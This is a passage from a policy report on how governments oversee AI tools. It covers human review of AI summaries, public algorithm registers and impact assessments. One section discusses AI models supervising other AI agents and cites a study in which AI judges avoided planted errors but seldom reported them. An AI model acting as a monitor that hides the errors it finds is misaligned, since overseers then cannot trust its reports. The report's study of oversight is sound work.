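The third step is too strong if it means that reviewers are useless, because the Colorado adjudicators and the clinical note checkers were of some use. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials about algorithmic decision tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, while some ignored it and few simply deferred to it. But an official's own judgement is a weak safeguard if she cannot tell when the tool is wrong, and the food stamp caseworkers often could not. A weaker version of the step, that review often fails and agencies rarely know how often, is well supported and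 is enough for the rest of the argument.

The fourth step is a political claim that experiments can't settle, but the British asylum dispute fits it well. When people doubt the summaries, ministers reply that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and so avoid having to show that the summaries are accurate. Individuals also tend to get the blame. After the invented West Ham match, the police watchdog opened conduct investigations into five people at West Midlands Police, but nobody in Britain was responsible for investigating Copilot.

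The usual argument for human review is that some is better than none. The food stamp experiment modestly supports this, since caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion still gave the right answer about one time in five, and without them every wrong suggestion would have gone straight to a client. Review also does more than catch mistakes. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of the fairness that human oversight should serve. A claimant can ask an official to explain a decision and reconsider it.

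Green would keep human review, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed form of review will work. The public would then have to approve the case before the agency adopted the tool. Under such a rule, the Home Office would have had to find out how many bad summaries its caseworkers catch before giving the tool to all of them. The evidence requirement seems the strongest part of his proposal, because people who argue that review can be designed better should be willing to test whether their design works.

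### A time budget for checking

Whether officials check properly depends heavily on how long checking takes. Suppose the sixty-page file in Anna Berg's invented case takes an hour to read carefully and 15 minutes to condense into notes. Reading the AI's half-page summary takes five minutes, and finding each of its 12 factual claims in the file takes a minute.

| What the caseworker does | Minutes per file | Hours for 30 files | Errors she could catch |
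|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file and writes her own notes, without AI | 75 | 37.5 | No AI errors to catch |
| Reads only the summary | 5 | 2.5 | Almost none |
| Checks each claim in the summary against the file | 17 | 8.5 | The invention that Berg's sister lives with her |
| Reads the summary and the whole file | 65 | 32.5 | The invention, the missing hospital note and the missing bad days |

All the times are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. The only check that can find omissions takes 65 minutes and saves ten. Most of the apparent saving comes from not reading the file. If managers expected the tool to speed up the work and raised the caseload from 30 files a week to 50, staff would have 45 minutes for each file, less than the hour it takes to read one.

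The trade-off between saving time and catching errors is better for other kinds of work. An official who asks for a draft email already knows what she meant to say, so she can check it in seconds. A summary may also help her read a file faster by showing her what to look for. And a caseworker who would have skimmed the file loses less by relying on a summary than one who would have read every page.

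Where people did check the drafts, measured time savings were often small. In the Colorado trial, average drafting time fell by four seconds. The tool sped up claims that were already quick, but on complex ones the adjudicators spent the time saved on editing. In the studies of clinical notes, doctors took about four and a half minutes to edit each draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians almost always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients, and that time savings were inconsistent even though many clinicians felt less burdened.

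### "Untenable" after staff cuts

Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule", as quoted on his university's website by Hindi (2025). Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

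Rojas wants AI agents to do IT and security work and report back to staff. He would give them minimal privileges and let them run without a person only where the agency had analysed its networks and had a good risk management framework. His department would monitor the networks and tools continuously. He was not announcing a policy, and his remarks did not cover decisions on food stamps, which his department also oversees. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of human review at the same event.

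Still, the remark shows a problem with using AI to make up for lost staff. The shortage that makes the tool attractive also leaves too few people to check its output. Rojas at least admitted this and offered a substitute for human review. An agency that officially requires review but whose reviewers lack the time to do it has no reason to look for a substitute.

### What improves detection

Links from each claim to its source make checking faster, but the summaries in the British asylum pilot lacked them. Gosciak and colleagues recommend that chatbots quote policy documents word for word, though they have not yet reported whether this improves caseworkers' accuracy. Layout also matters. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a user study in which people verified a summary more accurately and quickly when the evidence was arranged around it on screen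 than when they used a conventional linear display.

Links don't lead reviewers to facts that the summary omits. A tool could also show which pages of a file the summary had not used, so Berg's hospital note would stand out. Some other popular remedies have disappointed. According to the review on medical training, explanations of an AI's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found little evidence that warnings work, and they worry that warnings might put people off good advice.

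An agency could run a small version of the food stamp and mammogram experiments, planting errors to see how well its own staff catch them. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a missing date or a dropped qualification, and someone must remove them before the decision goes out.

Random re-checks find errors that nobody planted as a test. State and federal teams already audit a random selection of Colorado's unemployment decisions every quarter, and they could compare any AI text with the file at the same time. The Home Office also re-checks summaries, perhaps as few as 0.3% of them, but a summary with a serious omission can still pass under its standard.

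Logged corrections show whether reviewers change the AI's drafts. The Colorado researchers could report the 22% figure only because their software kept both the AI's draft and the final version. An official who accepts hundreds of drafts unchanged may have an excellent tool or may have stopped reading, and re-checking some of those files would show which. If a tool deletes its drafts, as Draft One does, nobody can check what reviewers changed.

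Agencies can also direct reviewers to the outputs that need them most, but those outputs are hard to identify. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes an AI that checked about 7,000 fields in 200 applications. On average, 76% of its checks needed no human attention because they were either correct or contained an obvious error, such as a misplaced digit. But the researchers knew which checks were correct only because they had evaluated them. An official using the tool would still have to work out which checks made up the other 24%.

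Using AI models as additional reviewers looks more promising, since they flagged unsupported sentences that human readers had let through. They also raise false alarms, so someone has to check what they flag, but that is much less work than rereading everything.

### Agents that act as well as write

An AI agent might open Berg's file, request her medical records, compare them with the rules and prepare the refusal letter. The official would see the letter. If the agent had requested the wrong person's records, the letter might still be consistent with them, and the official would have to retrace the agent's work to find the error.

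The officials Schmitz and colleagues interviewed in Germany already had trouble supervising tools simpler than AI agents. Their compliance units step in when something changes, but agents change things all the time, so referring each change to a separate unit would take far too many resources. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight must move to the departments that use the agents. Staff there already have heavy workloads, and some see checking imperfect software as one more burden. The researchers suggest designing the supervision screens with these staff, using the terms they use at work, and handing a task back to a person when automated checks are not enough.

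Another option is to let one AI supervise another. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested this in a simulated court, where AI judges received the correct record and a lawyer's argument containing a planted error. Across eight models, the judges repeated the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. This is far better than the human reviewers did in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks are very different, and some models may have remembered the case rather than checked the record.

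The AI judges explicitly corrected the error in only 9% of rulings, or 25% when their instructions spelled out the duty to do so. That instruction raised the strongest model's rate from 53% to 84%. If an AI supervisor avoids an error without mentioning it, it protects that case, but the agency doesn't learn that the supervised tool is producing errors. Agencies that use AI supervisors would need to instruct them to report every error they find and give a staff member time to read the reports.

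## Whether public registers of government AI work

Governments set up algorithm registers partly to inform claimants, lawyers and journalists, who often don't know that a particular AI tool exists. The UK, the US, the Netherlands and Canada each run a national register, and how much a reader learns from one depends on what officials enter.

### One entry, field by field

Newcastle City Council, in north-east England, uses the transcription tool Magic Notes to write up conversations with people who need adult social care. Its entry on the UK register, *Magic Notes*, dates from December 2025. UK entries follow a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), with a short summary tier and a longer technical one.

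| Field | What the council wrote | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | An assistant director in adult social care | Nothing important |
| Supplier and purchase | Beam Up Limited; a pilot, then a 12-month negotiated contract | Whether any other supplier could bid |
| Alternatives considered | Magic Notes suited local needs | Which alternatives, if any |
| Models | Deepgram or OpenAI's Whisper for transcripts; an OpenAI language model for summaries | Which version of the language model |
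| Scale | Up to 6,000 hours of recordings in a year | How many people that covers |
| Human review | Staff must check each draft and correct errors and omissions | How often they find any |
| Appeals | Anyone can object, and staff then take notes by hand | How to dispute a note already on file |
| Impact assessment | A data protection assessment, approved in October 2025 | Its contents, which are not online |

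The council's entry is fuller than many. It discloses that the tool could misrepresent people with strong accents or unusual speech, and that its output informs care planning. But the evidence it offers against that risk, Beam's own figure of 98% transcription accuracy, is weak. At 150 words a minute, an hour's conversation contains about 9,000 words, so a 2% error rate would mean about 180 wrong words. The figure also doesn't measure omissions or inventions in the summary.

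According to the entry, Beam keeps recordings for at most 120 days, so a resident who first sees a mistaken note six months later will have no audio to check it against. The council's examples of firms that may receive the data include Eleven Labs, whose role it doesn't explain, but not Deepgram, which transcribes the speech. The council gives no start date for the pilot, so readers can't tell from the entry whether staff were recording real conversations before the data protection assessment was finished.

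A lawyer could use those gaps to ask useful questions. Most residents will never see the entry, but they should still hear about the tool because staff must ask for consent before recording.

### What each government has to list

The four registers cover different things, which makes their totals a poor guide to how much AI each government uses.

| Register | Latest count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
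| UK | 155 record pages, November 2026 | Tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with it directly |
| US | 3,611 uses, of which 445 high-impact, 2025 | Most federal AI uses, including internal ones |
| Netherlands | 1,000 algorithms, mid-2025 | Government algorithms, whether or not they use AI |
| Canada | About 400 systems, late 2025 | Federal AI systems, including internal ones |

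The UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Its use was voluntary at first, and nearly all departments ignored it. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records as of May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so about two years of voluntary publication had produced six.

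Counts have risen since then, and they differ mostly because of their dates. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site, gives 125 records in early 2026. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent compilation, lists 136 from 73 public bodies. GOV.UK's own index, headed *Document type*, had reached 155 by November 2026. Tesseract's count was therefore probably right at the time, and it averages fewer than two records per body.

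The mandate covers ministerial and non-ministerial departments and agencies that serve the public. It doesn't cover councils, so Newcastle's entry was voluntary. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the Ada Lovelace Institute has asked the government to make councils register their transcription tools.

Departments have to publish a record once a tool reaches the pilot stage. But the guidance *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* lets them meet this requirement by showing how they plan to publish one, so a department can comply before it has put anything on the register.

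Exemptions follow freedom of information law. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), officials should publish whatever they would release if somebody formally requested the full record. They can obscure a field for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality, and in rare cases they can keep a tool's existence secret. Under the policy, officials should not apply the commercial exemption too broadly, and buyers should warn suppliers about publication when they invite bids. This is a sensible design, but the department that owns the tool also decides what to withhold.

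The US inventories began with an executive order that Donald Trump issued in 2020. Studies give different numbers of reporting agencies because they count different groups. GAO reviewed 11 selected agencies, while Brookings counted every agency that filed, 21 in 2023 and 41 in 2025. The two sets of figures are consistent, since GAO's 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses for 2024, about half of the roughly 2,130 that Brookings' percentages imply for the whole government that year. Neither total includes the Defense Department, certain intelligence agencies, or national security and research uses at other agencies.

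The Dutch register opened in 2022, after parliament had pressed for one, and covers simple decision rules as well as AI. A register limited to AI would not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple rule.

Canada's register is the newest, with a first version published by the federal government in November 2025. Most of its entries describe tools for staff rather than for the public. The UK's register would leave out many of these, because it only has to include internal tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Canada's register is too recent for there to be much evidence on its accuracy, readership or effects.

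The European Union is also building a database of high-risk AI. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) why the database won't replace national registers. It centres on products, which suppliers must register before selling them or putting them into use, and it excludes simple algorithms that award or claw back benefits. Public bodies that use high-risk AI will have to register too, but entries on policing, migration and asylum will go into a section closed to the public. The duties behind the database have also been postponed to December 2027.

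### How much the registers miss

The best test of coverage is the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). The court asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used, then compared the answers with the Dutch register. The organisations named 433 systems, of which 5% were in the register.

That figure makes the register look worse than it was. The 433 systems included 167 experiments and 141 that the organisations had already abandoned, which leaves about 125 in regular use. If all 22 registered systems were among those, the register covered about 18% of them. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* adds that organisations did not have to register every AI system, so some of the unregistered ones may have been harmless.

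But the organisations themselves decided which systems were harmless. They classed most of their systems as minimal risk, and for more than half of them had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, pointed out that they had an incentive to choose the lowest category because it spared them the extra requirements. He wanted some outside control over that choice.

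The register has grown since then, from 675 entries in January 2025 to 1,000 by that summer. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that more than half of Dutch municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing, and it called for a legal duty to register. The government turned this down in September 2025. In a letter to parliament, the interior ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the state secretary, E. van Marum, said the time was not yet right for such a duty. He relied on departments' promises to register their high-risk AI by the end of the year, and asked the government's internal auditors to test how complete and accurate the register was.

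Some of the entries that people harmed by algorithms would most want to read are among the slowest to appear. The Dutch finance ministry told parliament in June 2025 that the tax office and customs would finish registering their algorithms that year. Its benefits office, which now pays childcare benefit, would finish in 2026, more than five years after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the government.

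The UK has no comparison like the Court of Audit's. Departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool in scope that they had identified by that March. These records cover only the tools that departments had found and chosen to count, and they exclude arm's-length bodies, although the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes the result as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The asylum tools are missing, which shows how large the gaps can be.

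### Why Copilot rarely has an entry

Registers work fairly well for a named system with one purpose and a team that owns it. One example is GOV.UK Chat, a UK government chatbot for the public. In its entry in the UK register, the technology department (DSIT) names Anthropic as the supplier of the language model and describes how the system retrieves government web pages.

A general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft Copilot has many uses, so the UK scope policy tries to base inclusion on the use rather than the software. It excludes civil servants' ad hoc use of Copilot to transcribe and summarise internal meetings, because no significant decision follows. But it covers a tool that summarises text from members of the public for officials who will base decisions on the summary.

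A caseworker who has just used Copilot to summarise a meeting can paste a claimant's letter into the same window in under a minute. On a strict reading of the rules, her department may then have to publish a record of this second use. But no project has started, nobody has signed a contract for that purpose, and her manager may not know. The Newcastle form has fields for a senior responsible owner, a procurement route and an impact assessment, and all three would be blank for her use of Copilot.

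If she uses a personal ChatGPT account, her employer has even less information about it. A register can contain only what somebody in the organisation knows about, and staff who break the rules have good reason not to report it. According to NL Times (2024), the Dutch Court of Audit also left out employees' ad hoc use of programs such as ChatGPT, so its count of 433 systems understated the AI that officials were using.

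American agencies list many internal tools, but they do so inconsistently. Brookings found that some listed statistical programming languages as AI uses while others did not. Some listed the same tool several times for different offices, with different risk ratings. Separate entries for each office are more informative than one entry for a whole department, provided that the offices use the same definitions.

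A more useful register entry for an AI assistant would state which staff have it, whether they may put case files into it, and how they may use the results. An anonymous staff survey could then estimate how many follow those rules. The survey would also detect unapproved use, which a list of products cannot, although staff would under-report it. A claimant would still need a note on her file to learn whether a caseworker had summarised it with AI.

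### Blank, thin and deleted fields

A register entry can also contain little useful information. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation in the 2025 US inventory lacked some of the required information about managing risk. The required fields cover testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals, which an affected person would most want to know about.

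The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement, had also done badly the year before. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025), from the Washington think tank New America, examined the department's 2024 list of 198 AI uses. The form had improved since 2022, when it asked for little more than a summary and a stage of development, but for 90% of the uses officials had left three important questions unanswered: whether the tool could cause harm, how they reduced disparities between groups, and how people could appeal.

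In July 2026, about three months after a government-wide deadline for high-impact systems to have safeguards or shut down, DHS published an updated AI inventory. The update filled in most of the missing sections, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with January's version and found that some entries now contained less information.

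- **Licence plates.** Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its "License Plate Capture and Analysis" tool back from operational to pilot and deleted every safeguard field. DHS had said that the tool went into operation in September 2025. A pilot is exempt from the minimum safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration, and ICE did not explain the change.
- **Travellers' identity.** Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a mobile identity tool from high-impact and erased risk information it had already supplied. It gave no reason.
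- **Translation.** ICE revealed that a live translation service, used in immigration interviews, had been running since June 2025. January's list had put it at the stage before deployment.

The licence-plate deletion removed less information than it appears to, because all of those fields had read "in-progress". The public lost only a statement that safeguards were on the way. CBP's deletion is harder to defend, since its staff had written real answers. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said CBP had "deleted the evidence" of its work. A lower risk rating may have been correct, but the old answers would have helped outsiders judge that.

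Risk ratings also vary between offices that should be applying the same definition. Brookings found that ICE did not rate a use as high-impact if its output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while CBP rated such uses as high-impact but noted that officials did not rely on them alone. Across the government, 32 uses lost their higher rating between 2024 and 2025, and eight gained one. The downgraded uses included nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement, and more than half of the downgrades rested on the principal-basis test. Another 175 uses kept the rating under the new definition. The inventory's list of high-impact uses therefore depends partly on which office rated each use.

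In Britain's register, uninformative answers are a bigger problem than blank fields. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) completed nearly every field about the software that scans claimants' letters for signs of vulnerability. It entered "N/A" for required training, although staff have to act on the software's daily list. It entered "None" for sensitive attributes, explaining that the system first redacts personal details. But the software looks for signs of mental illness, and a letter about depression still contains health information after the name is removed. The department also listed the types of impact assessment it had carried out without describing their findings.

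No regulator routinely checks these answers before publication. In the US, outsiders have done most of the checking by comparing successive versions of the lists, which the format makes difficult. The consolidated lists for 2023 and 2024 left out the identification numbers needed to follow a system from year to year. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which worked for just over 1,000 of them. An agency can unintentionally prevent a match by renaming a tool.

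### Who reads the entries

None of the four governments has published much about who visits its register or what visitors do afterwards. In March 2026 the UK's Government Digital Service evaluated whether its records increased public understanding and trust, using what it describes as an analysis of published records. That method could show whether the entries were clear, but measuring trust would require asking people who had read them. The summary on the service's website does not give the findings.

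In *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks' research for the government, a diverse group of citizens wanted information that was easy to understand and easy to find, including for people without an internet connection. A technical form on a government website doesn't provide that. One interviewee told Computer Weekly that the Dutch register was a step forward but also a barrier, because people had to go and look for it, and suggested moving towards some kind of logo. A label on the letter or web page would reach people when the information was useful to them.

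Australia instead required each federal agency to publish its own statement about AI from February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) described a study led by University of Sydney researchers in which many of the statements were hard to find or uninformative. A central register at least makes such information easy to find.

The people who use registers seem to be specialists. Van Marum told the Dutch parliament that the register was aimed mainly at citizens but increasingly served public bodies, regulators and researchers. In the US, GAO, think tanks and trade reporters have based studies or stories on the inventories. FedScoop's story about the deleted licence-plate fields, for example, began with an inventory entry, and readers outside Washington could learn from it without opening a spreadsheet.

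Registers have done much less to expose failures. An academic spotted the invented sources in Deloitte's welfare review, and a member of West Midlands Police traced the invented football match to Copilot. The Home Office published the 9% failure rate from its pilot of asylum summaries in an evaluation report rather than a register entry, and campaigners needed freedom of information requests to learn how the summaries had performed since the rollout. Robodebt and the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI reached the courts before their countries had a register. This is partly because neither West Midlands Police nor Deloitte had a duty to register anything. But register entries also describe what a tool is meant to do, and people usually learn of a failure from someone who has seen the tool's output.

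A department can also cite the register in its own defence. In a freedom of information dispute before the UK's information regulator, the ICO, the DWP pointed to the ATRS exemptions and to the repository of published records. Pointing to published records is reasonable if they answer the request, but it is a poor reply to a request for details the department left out.

### Registers kept by outsiders

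In 2023 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched its own register, Tracking Automated Government, compiled largely from freedom of information requests and other public sources. At launch it listed about 40 tools, several times as many as the official register had at the time.

Outsiders who keep their own registers can list tools that officials would rather not mention. They can also record a department's refusal to answer, which official registers seldom do. But they can't compel anyone to reply, they depend on grants and on staff with time to chase requests, and a department can change a tool without telling them. Their registers are therefore better at showing gaps in official lists than at describing what each tool currently does.

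Tesseract put 136 official records into one dataset, so that a reader can compare departments or see which kinds of tool recur. Someone could check that dataset against the Public Law Project's list and ask each department about any tool that appeared only on the list. This would be an inexpensive British version of the Dutch audit, though it would still miss tools that nobody outside government had heard of.

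### Whether compiling an entry changes the tool

Defenders of registers reasonably argue that compiling one could improve oversight even if nobody outside government reads it, which answers the complaint that few members of the public do. Officials have to find out what their department is running before they can publish a list, and they have to explain each tool in writing. Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025), a report of a British conference discussion, makes this argument about the ATRS, which obliges departments to describe a tool's role and context. The Government Digital Service asked each organisation to map all the tools in scope, and says the work is building a valuable picture.

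The argument is plausible, since Dutch auditors found that for 35% of the AI systems in use, nobody knew whether they met expectations, in some cases because no one had set goals. If officials had been required to enter a goal on a form, they might have chosen one. But they might equally have written a sentence like Newcastle's, which lists improved accuracy and less paperwork as benefits without a target for either.

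Van Marum reported growing awareness and maturity in the Dutch government since the register opened. He credited several things, including a national framework for algorithms, human rights assessments and the EU's AI Act, so the register's own contribution is unknown. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that only 5% of registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment, so registering the other 95% had not led officials to carry one out.

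The strongest evidence comes from DHS. In its revised inventory, DHS raised the classification of the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, to high-impact and added information about its risks. Officials had evidently looked at the tool again. But DHS still wrote that an appeal process was not applicable, although Bowman warned that an error could stop somebody from travelling or lead to their detention.

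ICE also retired Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely an immigrant was to abscond. New America had used the 2024 inventory to question how heavily officers relied on the score. DHS gave no reason for retiring the tool, so it is unclear whether its inventory entry played a part. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool hadn't helped ICE as intended.

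A register entry has less influence on decisions about a tool when it is published late. The Home Office is completing the records for its asylum tools after caseworkers have come to depend on them. Newcastle published its entry after running a pilot, signing a contract and approving the data protection assessment. By then, a blank under "alternatives considered" could embarrass the council but couldn't easily change the purchase. UK teams may submit a record while a tool is still in development, but they don't have to. If a draft entry were due before the contract was signed, an official who couldn't fill in a field could ask the supplier while the council still had some bargaining power.

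## Whether impact assessments work

Register entries often appear after an agency has signed the contract. Officials are meant to carry out an impact assessment earlier, while they can still redesign a tool or drop it. Canada has required these assessments for federal automated decisions since 2019, and the United States and the European Union have since written their own versions.

### How Canada scores a system

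The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets rules for the federal civil service, runs the assessment as an online questionnaire. Officials must first decide whether the country's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers about 97 institutions and any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes pilots that affect real clients and tools that only summarise a client's file for the officer who decides eligibility. The directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own legislation and pays the national child benefit. The closest Canadian counterpart to the Dutch childcare benefits office therefore has no duty under the directive to assess its risk models.

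The scoring has five steps, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

1. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The total is the raw impact score.
2. They answer 41 questions about safeguards, such as consultation, audit trails and appeals, worth up to 77 points. This total is the mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, the raw score falls by 15%. Otherwise it stays the same.
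4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, puts the system in one of four impact levels.
5. Officials carry out the duties for that level, repeat the assessment just before launch and publish the second version.

The duties below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

| Impact level | Score | Expert review | Public notice | Final decision | Approval to launch |
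|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or none | 0–25% | None | None | Can be automated | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | Can be automated | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and a published description | A human | The department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and a published description | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

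### Scoring a benefits-letter tool

Suppose a Canadian department wants an assistant like the one in Anna Berg's invented case, which summarises a disability claimant's file and drafts the decision letter. If the assistant only drafted letters after an officer had decided, the department could probably class it as document drafting, which the directive does not cover. But the officer reads its summary before deciding, so the directive applies.

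The subjects and maximum scores below are real, while the answers and points are invented.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Answer for this tool | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Effects on disadvantaged groups and people with disabilities | Nearly all clients have a disability | 13 of 22 |
| System | What it can do and who developed it | It writes text, and a vendor built it | 9 of 17 |
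| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs | Not reliably | 9 of 15 |
| Decision | What kind of decision it supports | Entitlement to a benefit | 4 of 8 |
| Impact | Effects on income, health and rights, and whether they can be reversed | Serious, but an appeal can usually reverse them | 25 of 52 |
| Data | Personal information and its sensitivity | Medical records from several sources | 32 of 55 |

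The raw score is 92 out of 169, or 54%, which is Level III. The score stays there if the department earns 61 points for its safeguards, but if it earns 62, the score falls to 78, or 46%, and the tool drops to Level II. With that one extra point, a human no longer has to make the final decision, and the department's top official no longer has to approve the launch.

Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that buys a commercial language model may not know how the vendor trained it or how it treats disability. If these unknown answers lowered the raw score by ten points, the tool would drop to Level II even if the department had added no safeguards.

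The assessment might also miss the error that hurt Berg. The 2023 directive requires departments to test for bias and other factors that could make outcomes unfair, but it does not mention the accuracy of what a system writes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes adding accuracy to these tests. It would also require departments to record complaints and officers' overrides of a system, and to use those records to fix it. The record of overrides would be especially useful for a summariser, though it would not include omissions that officers never notice.

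### What Canadian departments have published

Departments were slow to comply. Early on, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reports that 18 had been published by 2024, five years after the directive took effect. The directive covers roughly 97 institutions, so about 80 or more had published none, though some of those may have had no system to assess. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Treasury Board team overseeing the assessment calls it a work in progress.

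The government's AI register later listed 409 systems. Many of these need no assessment because they play no part in decisions about people, so the 18 assessments don't imply a compliance rate of 4%. However, *Bureaucratic Silences* classes 86% of the registered systems as internal, and these could include tools that affect such decisions, such as a summariser that officers use on claimants' files. Nobody outside government can work out how many assessments are missing without examining each system.

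The published assessments also led to different amounts of scrutiny. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage employment insurance work, officials arrived at a raw score of 30 and Level I, so the tool needed no expert review or public notice. Level I may have been right. But expert reviewers are supposed to check the answers and confirm the level, and a project that officials wrongly score at Level I never gets a reviewer.

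In another Government of Canada assessment, the 15% reduction lowered the raw score from 54 to 46. Both scores fall in Level II on today's scale, so the reduction would not change the department's duties. The mitigation score was 37, below today's threshold of 62, so officials presumably used an older version of the questionnaire with fewer points available.

It is hard to tell whether any of these assessments changed a system. Comparing the version from the design stage with the one from just before launch would show what officials had altered, but the rules require departments to publish only the later one. Departments' responses to expert reviewers could also show this. They are expected to explain what they changed or why they refused a recommendation, but need only consider publishing the response. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive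 on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of publication among the directive's challenges.

### The American rules and the April 2026 deadline

The US rules apply to fewer systems but have a harsher penalty. In memorandum M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025, OMB gave agencies 365 days to document seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum that had set a similar deadline for December 2024. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a law review article, treats both documents as "intermediate instruments", tools that turn broad principles into working procedures.

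Agencies must:

1. test the system before deployment, by querying it if the vendor won't share the model;
2. complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it;
3. monitor the system for harm and for changes after deployment;
4. train the people who use it;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
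7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, describe the data, and cover the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk then signs it. This would be a demanding test for a tool like Berg's, because the agency would need evidence that decisions were at least as good as when officers read the files themselves.

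### Four ways past the safeguards

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines AI as high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. AI can meet this definition whether or not a human oversees the decision, but agencies often reason that if a tool only supports an officer, it cannot be the principal basis.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, extended this reasoning to hiring. It told agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM holds that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work has supplied the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said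 "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact.

OPM's argument would hold if officials reliably did all that checking, but the experiments with caseworkers and recruiters suggest that they often don't. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clear instructions but objected that an AI summary or recommendation about a candidate could strongly influence who gets the job. Canada reached the opposite conclusion from OPM about the same kind of tool, and its guide lists software that screens résumés to choose interviewees as in scope.

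The second way is through **determinations** that a use is not high-impact. OMB presumes that certain uses, including many in law enforcement, immigration and benefits, are high-impact when they serve as a principal basis for a decision. An official can overturn that presumption by writing to the agency's chief AI officer. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the January 2026 inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

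One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool's output is limited to standardised addresses and is not a principal basis for action. But officers use addresses to decide which doors to knock on, so an extraction error could send them to the wrong home. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the department's classifications "jarring".

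Pilots, such as ICE's relabelled licence-plate tool, are also exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out where possible. OMB still wants agencies to apply the practices to pilots where practicable, but it sets no maximum length or number of people, so agencies have a lot of room to decide what counts as limited.

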